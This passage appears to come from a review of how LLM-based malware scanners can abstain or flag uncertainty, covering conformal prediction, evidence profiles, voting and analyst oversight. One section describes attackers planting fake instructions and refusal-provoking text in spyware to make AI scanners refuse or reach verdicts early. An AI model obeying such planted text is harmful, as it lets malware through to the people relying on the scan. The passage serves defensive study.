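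A different method gives the network an extra "unknown" class and trains it on examples of things that belong to no known class. Hein and colleagues had shown that a network can still become certain of an ordinary class far from its training data, even with such an extra class. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, fixed this by squaring the hidden features in the score of the new class:

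$$z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_j w_j h_j^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

The ordinary scores grow in proportion to $h$, while the "unknown" score grows with the square of $h$. If scaling up the input makes the hidden features ten times as large, the ordinary scores become about ten times as large and the "unknown" score about a hundred times as large, so with enough scaling the "unknown" score eventually becomes the highest.

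Rashid and colleagues tested image classifiers, setting each one's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that the classifiers also accepted, averaged over six collections.

| Training images | Ordinary network | Density of hidden states | Plain "unknown" class | "Unknown" class with squared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11% | 48% | 3% | 7% |
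| Clothing | 71% | 35% | 2% | 2% |
| House numbers | 24% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 51% | 38% | 6% | 6% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 77% | 66% | 28% | 26% |

The two "unknown" classes did about equally well on these realistic images. The squared features made a difference only on random noise scaled up 10,000 times. The new method accepted none of that noise, while the plain class sometimes accepted all of it. Both "unknown" classes had 300,000 miscellaneous images as training examples, which probably explains much of their advantage over the first two columns.

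The guarantee about far-away inputs matters little for language models. Most of them use layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size, and Rashid and colleagues point out that a network with this layer can't become arbitrarily confident on far-away inputs. The rescaling also stops the squared score from outgrowing the others, so a language model with this extra class would depend entirely on its examples of the unknown. Rashid and colleagues leave language models to future work.

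For malware, both methods measure whether an input is unusual rather than whether it is dangerous. A harmless program in a rare programming language may lie far from everything in the training data, while a credential stealer in a well-documented package of mostly ordinary code may lie close to the harmless examples. An "unknown" class is also limited because, as Bendale and Boult pointed out, nobody can collect examples of every unknown.

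### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction starts from a detector's scores and adds a guarantee about the error rate. To limit missed attacks, it works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ known attacks that the detector didn't train on, and record the attack probability it gives each one.
2. Choose a tolerable miss rate $\alpha$, such as 5%, and take the $k$-th lowest of those probabilities as a cut-off, where $k$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. With 99 attacks, $k$ is 5.
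3. For a new file, rule out "malicious" only if its attack probability is below the cut-off.
4. Use known harmless files in the same way to decide when to rule out "benign".

If one label remains, the system gives it as the verdict. If both remain, or neither does, the system withholds its verdict.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new attack comes from the same source as the 99 known ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of them all. Only five of those places are below the cut-off, so

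$$P(\text{"malicious" ruled out} \mid \text{attack}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

This holds however bad the detector is. A poor detector just leaves both labels standing more often.

The counting argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 attacks is equally likely. A new kind of attack breaks this assumption because it comes from a different source than the other 99. Suppose the cut-off is 0.04 and the detector gives 40 of 100 attacks of a new kind a 0.01 probability of being malicious. The system rules out "malicious" for at least those 40, so its miss rate on the new attacks is at least 40% instead of the guaranteed 5%, and nothing in its output shows that the guarantee no longer holds. An adversary who keeps revising an attack until its score is low also breaks exchangeability.

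Similarly, in Biswas's test, a ProtectAI-v2 threshold set on harmless direct prompts produced far too many false alarms on harmless documents. Adding recent attacks to the calibration set helps only after someone has caught and labelled them, so it can't help with the first ones.

The guarantee would also be of little use if the developer calibrated on all inputs together, because when attacks are rare, a system that calls everything benign is almost always right. The procedure above therefore treats attacks and harmless files separately.

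### Adding evidence

Giving the model better evidence can also reduce the need to withhold a verdict. In Rizzo and Ropek's first run, the three main models scanned five packages, and only four of their 15 verdicts were "malicious". Rizzo and Ropek then scanned the same packages again with structured findings added to the prompt. These findings came from 16 "capability profiles", each describing a known pattern of attack.

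A profile is a list of conditions with points attached. The credential theft profile, for example, adds points if a compiled file can read files and send data over a network, and more if it does both within one function. It also adds points if the tools that search for suspicious text found no trace of either activity. That is a clean result for those tools, but it can also be a sign of concealment. When the total passes a threshold, the system puts the matched conditions into the prompt before the model starts to reason, but the model still makes the final decision.

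| Model | "Malicious" verdicts, first run | "Malicious" verdicts, second run | Stated confidence, first run | Stated confidence, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Small 3 14B | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.85 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In total, 12 of 15 verdicts were "malicious", and the other three, all from Mistral, were "highly suspicious". The share of verdicts short of "malicious" dropped from 73% to 20%. According to the abstract, the profiles eliminate the 73% failure rate entirely, which contradicts the paper's results. No "benign" verdicts remained, so the claim would be true if only those counted as failures, but then the first run's failure rate would have been 40%, not 73%.

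Llama reversed all five of its verdicts from wrong to right, but its stated confidence stayed at 0.95. That confidence therefore didn't indicate whether a verdict was correct.

The improvement is large, but the same team built the packages and the profiles. One profile, which flags compiled files that lack the structure their type requires, matched all five packages, and for one of them it was the only profile to reach a high score. All five shared this flaw because Rizzo and Ropek had built them in the same way. The profiles also come from patterns in malware that Panther had already studied. An attack that matches none of them adds nothing to the prompt, so the model has the same information as in the first run. A fairer test would use packages from people who hadn't seen the profiles.

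Rizzo and Ropek also scanned a few legitimate packages, nine according to part of the text and ten according to the results table. All received a "benign" verdict, but with no false alarms in ten packages, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%. Two packages scored high enough on at least one profile to count as malicious, and the model correctly overruled the finding. A model that can do this could also explain away a correct finding about a real attack.

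Adding text to the prompt doesn't always help. Ng (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis*, gave several models VirusTotal reports and asked them to explain what the malware did. Adding background passages from a collection of security texts frequently made the explanations worse, because the passages were only loosely related or led to generic write-ups. Ng measured explanations rather than verdicts, but the contrast with Panther's result still makes sense, since Panther added facts about the file in question instead of general knowledge.

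### Why a vote doesn't remove a shared error

A majority vote helps when models make different mistakes. If three models each miss 20% of attacks independently, the share that at least two of them miss is

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104$$

or about half the rate of a single model. If all three miss the same attacks, the vote misses 20% too. Most real cases are probably in between. Suppose that 15 of 100 attacks fool every model, and that each model also misses five of the other 85 at random. The vote then misses about 16. Adding more models could remove the last of these but not the 15.

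New attacks are likely to produce shared errors, because models learn from much of the same public text and a scanner gives them all the same evidence. The credential stealer in Panther's first run produced such an error. In the second run, a majority would have been right about all five packages. But the three models also relied on the profiles in that run, and would all lose that help on an attack that no profile describes.

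Voting works better when the voters use different evidence, as the three parts of *Trident* do. A system can also withhold a verdict when the models disagree, or raise an alarm when any model flags the input. The second rule would have caught all five packages in Panther's first run, because Mistral answered "suspicious" every time. However, it also raises more false alarms. If three models each independently flagged 4% of harmless files, the rule would flag 11.5% of them.

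### A failed analysis is not a clean result

In 2026, attackers began to exploit what happens when a model gives no verdict. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes an analysis of spyware that opened with fake instructions and text about topics that AI models refuse to discuss. The text had no effect on the program and was apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse, become confused or reach a verdict before reading the malicious part. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* describes a similar case from Ukraine, which the security company ESET attributed to a Russia-aligned group.

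Neither account shows that the trick worked against a real product. According to the analysis quoted in Schneier on Security, conventional checks such as pattern matching and behavioural rules still work on such files, and the trick mainly endangers simple systems whose first check is a language model. ESET likewise recommends combining AI with other layers of detection.

Whether the trick works depends largely on the software around the model, since a refusal is a miss only if that software lets the file through. The remedy is a design rule that a missing or partial analysis must never count as clean. A scanner that follows it would accept a "benign" verdict only if

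- the answer is complete and in the expected format,
- the model received every part of the file that can run, and
- the preceding steps, such as decompiling the file or running it in a sandbox, succeeded.

Anything else gets the status "not analysed", and the file waits for another tool or a person.

Researchers' own pipelines don't always separate these cases. Crull left out three of 1,085 malware samples because their analysis failed. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a deployed scanner would have to handle such samples. Crull also told Qwen in the prompt that an empty section of the report meant there was no evidence of that kind. This is literally true, but malware that does nothing in the sandbox also produces empty sections, and many attacks got past *Trident*'s rules this way.

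A refusal is also weak evidence that a package is malicious, since harmless packages rarely contain text that provokes one. But a harmless collection of test prompts for guard models would contain plenty of such text, so holding the file for review is safer than labeling it malicious. An attacker could abuse this rule too, by flooding reviewers with packages that cause refusals, so the system needs a second check that takes little compute and doesn't use a language model.

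### Do analysts catch the model's errors?

Most of these remedies end with a person looking at the file, but that person may not correct a wrong verdict.

*I'm trying to learn. . . and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, by Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues, describes interviews with 37 beginners who were trying to exploit 51 vulnerable programs, so it is poor evidence about how professionals check a malware verdict. Raff and colleagues nevertheless cite it for the claim that cybersecurity professionals failed to benefit from generative AI or to recognise its errors, and did no better than learners without it. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* repeats the claim.

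Two other studies found benefits. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novices and 24 experts for over 109 hours as they worked out what two compiled programs did. With a language model's help, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98% and matched that of the experts. The study also recorded harms from the models' help. It measured how well people understood a program, not whether they overturned a false "benign" verdict.

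*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) comes closer. In its experiment, 34 people judged phishing emails and 24 judged network intrusions. Working with a model reduced false alarms for phishing and misses for intrusions. But the model's tone, explanation style and how definite it sounded affected how much people trusted it, and they relied on it more in complex cases. This is worrying because unfamiliar attacks are often complex, and models can pass them as benign in a very definite tone.

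Analysts who use a model can also do better on average but worse on the cases where the model is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts working alone catch 70 of 100 attacks, including seven of the ten that a model wrongly calls benign. With the model's verdicts, they catch 88 of the 90 attacks it judges correctly but only two of the other ten. Their total rises from 70 to 90, but they catch five fewer of the attacks the model misjudges. To measure this loss, a study has to plant wrong verdicts among right ones, count how many of the wrong ones people overturn, and compare the result with a control group that judges the same files unaided.

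Warning people may not be enough. Raff and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had been taught about the risks of AI still showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. One plausible precaution is to have analysts record their own judgement before seeing the model's, though this loses some of the time the model saves.

### What withholding costs

| Remedy | Coverage (share of files that get a verdict) | Analyst time | False alarms |
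|---|---|---|---|
| "Inconclusive" in the prompt | Fell in Crull's test, mostly through the loss of correct verdicts | One review per inconclusive file | Rose in Crull's test |
| Rewards for abstaining | Falls as the penalty for a wrong answer rises | Rises with the number of abstentions | Not measured for security verdicts |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Loses 5% of familiar files at the usual setting, plus much new harmless software | High where software changes quickly | None, unless the system blocks unfamiliar files |
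| Conformal prediction | Falls as the promised error rate gets stricter | One review per file without a single label | Limited by the guarantee while new files resemble the calibration data |
| Structured findings | Unchanged | Experts have to write and update the rules | None in Panther's ten packages |
| Alarm if any model objects | Unchanged | More alerts to check | Up to the sum of the models' separate rates |
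| Holding failed analyses | Falls by the failure rate, which attackers can raise | One further check per failure | None, but some harmless files wait |

Analyst time is usually the scarcest of these. Raff and colleagues estimate that analyzing a single program in detail takes hours to weeks, and note that analysts already face hundreds or thousands of alerts. Suppose a registry receives 10,000 packages a day, ten of them malicious, and the system withholds its verdict on 200. At two hours each, the reviews take 400 hours, which is a full day's work for 50 analysts. If the 200 include six of the ten attacks, analysts spend about 67 hours for each attack they find. If the system withholds at random, they find one attack every five days on average and spend 2,000 hours on it.

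A second automated stage is far cheaper. At Panther's prices, Haiku costs about $0.02 per package and Sonnet 4.6 about $0.06. Sending the 200 doubtful packages to Sonnet would therefore cost $12 a day, while scanning all 10,000 with it would cost $600 instead of the $200 for Haiku. However, the evidence that Sonnet would do better comes from a single package. Deeper analysis by agents takes longer. Raff and colleagues describe a Cisco demonstration in which agents spent 46 minutes on one fairly simple sample. At that rate, the 200 packages would take about 153 hours of machine time.

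If the second stage settled 180 of the 200 cases, analysts would have 20 left, or 40 hours of work. But they would never see any attack that the second stage cleared. The operator therefore has to measure that stage's miss rate on files whose verdicts were withheld, because these are harder than ordinary packages. The operator also has to send an analyst a random sample of the files the stage clears.
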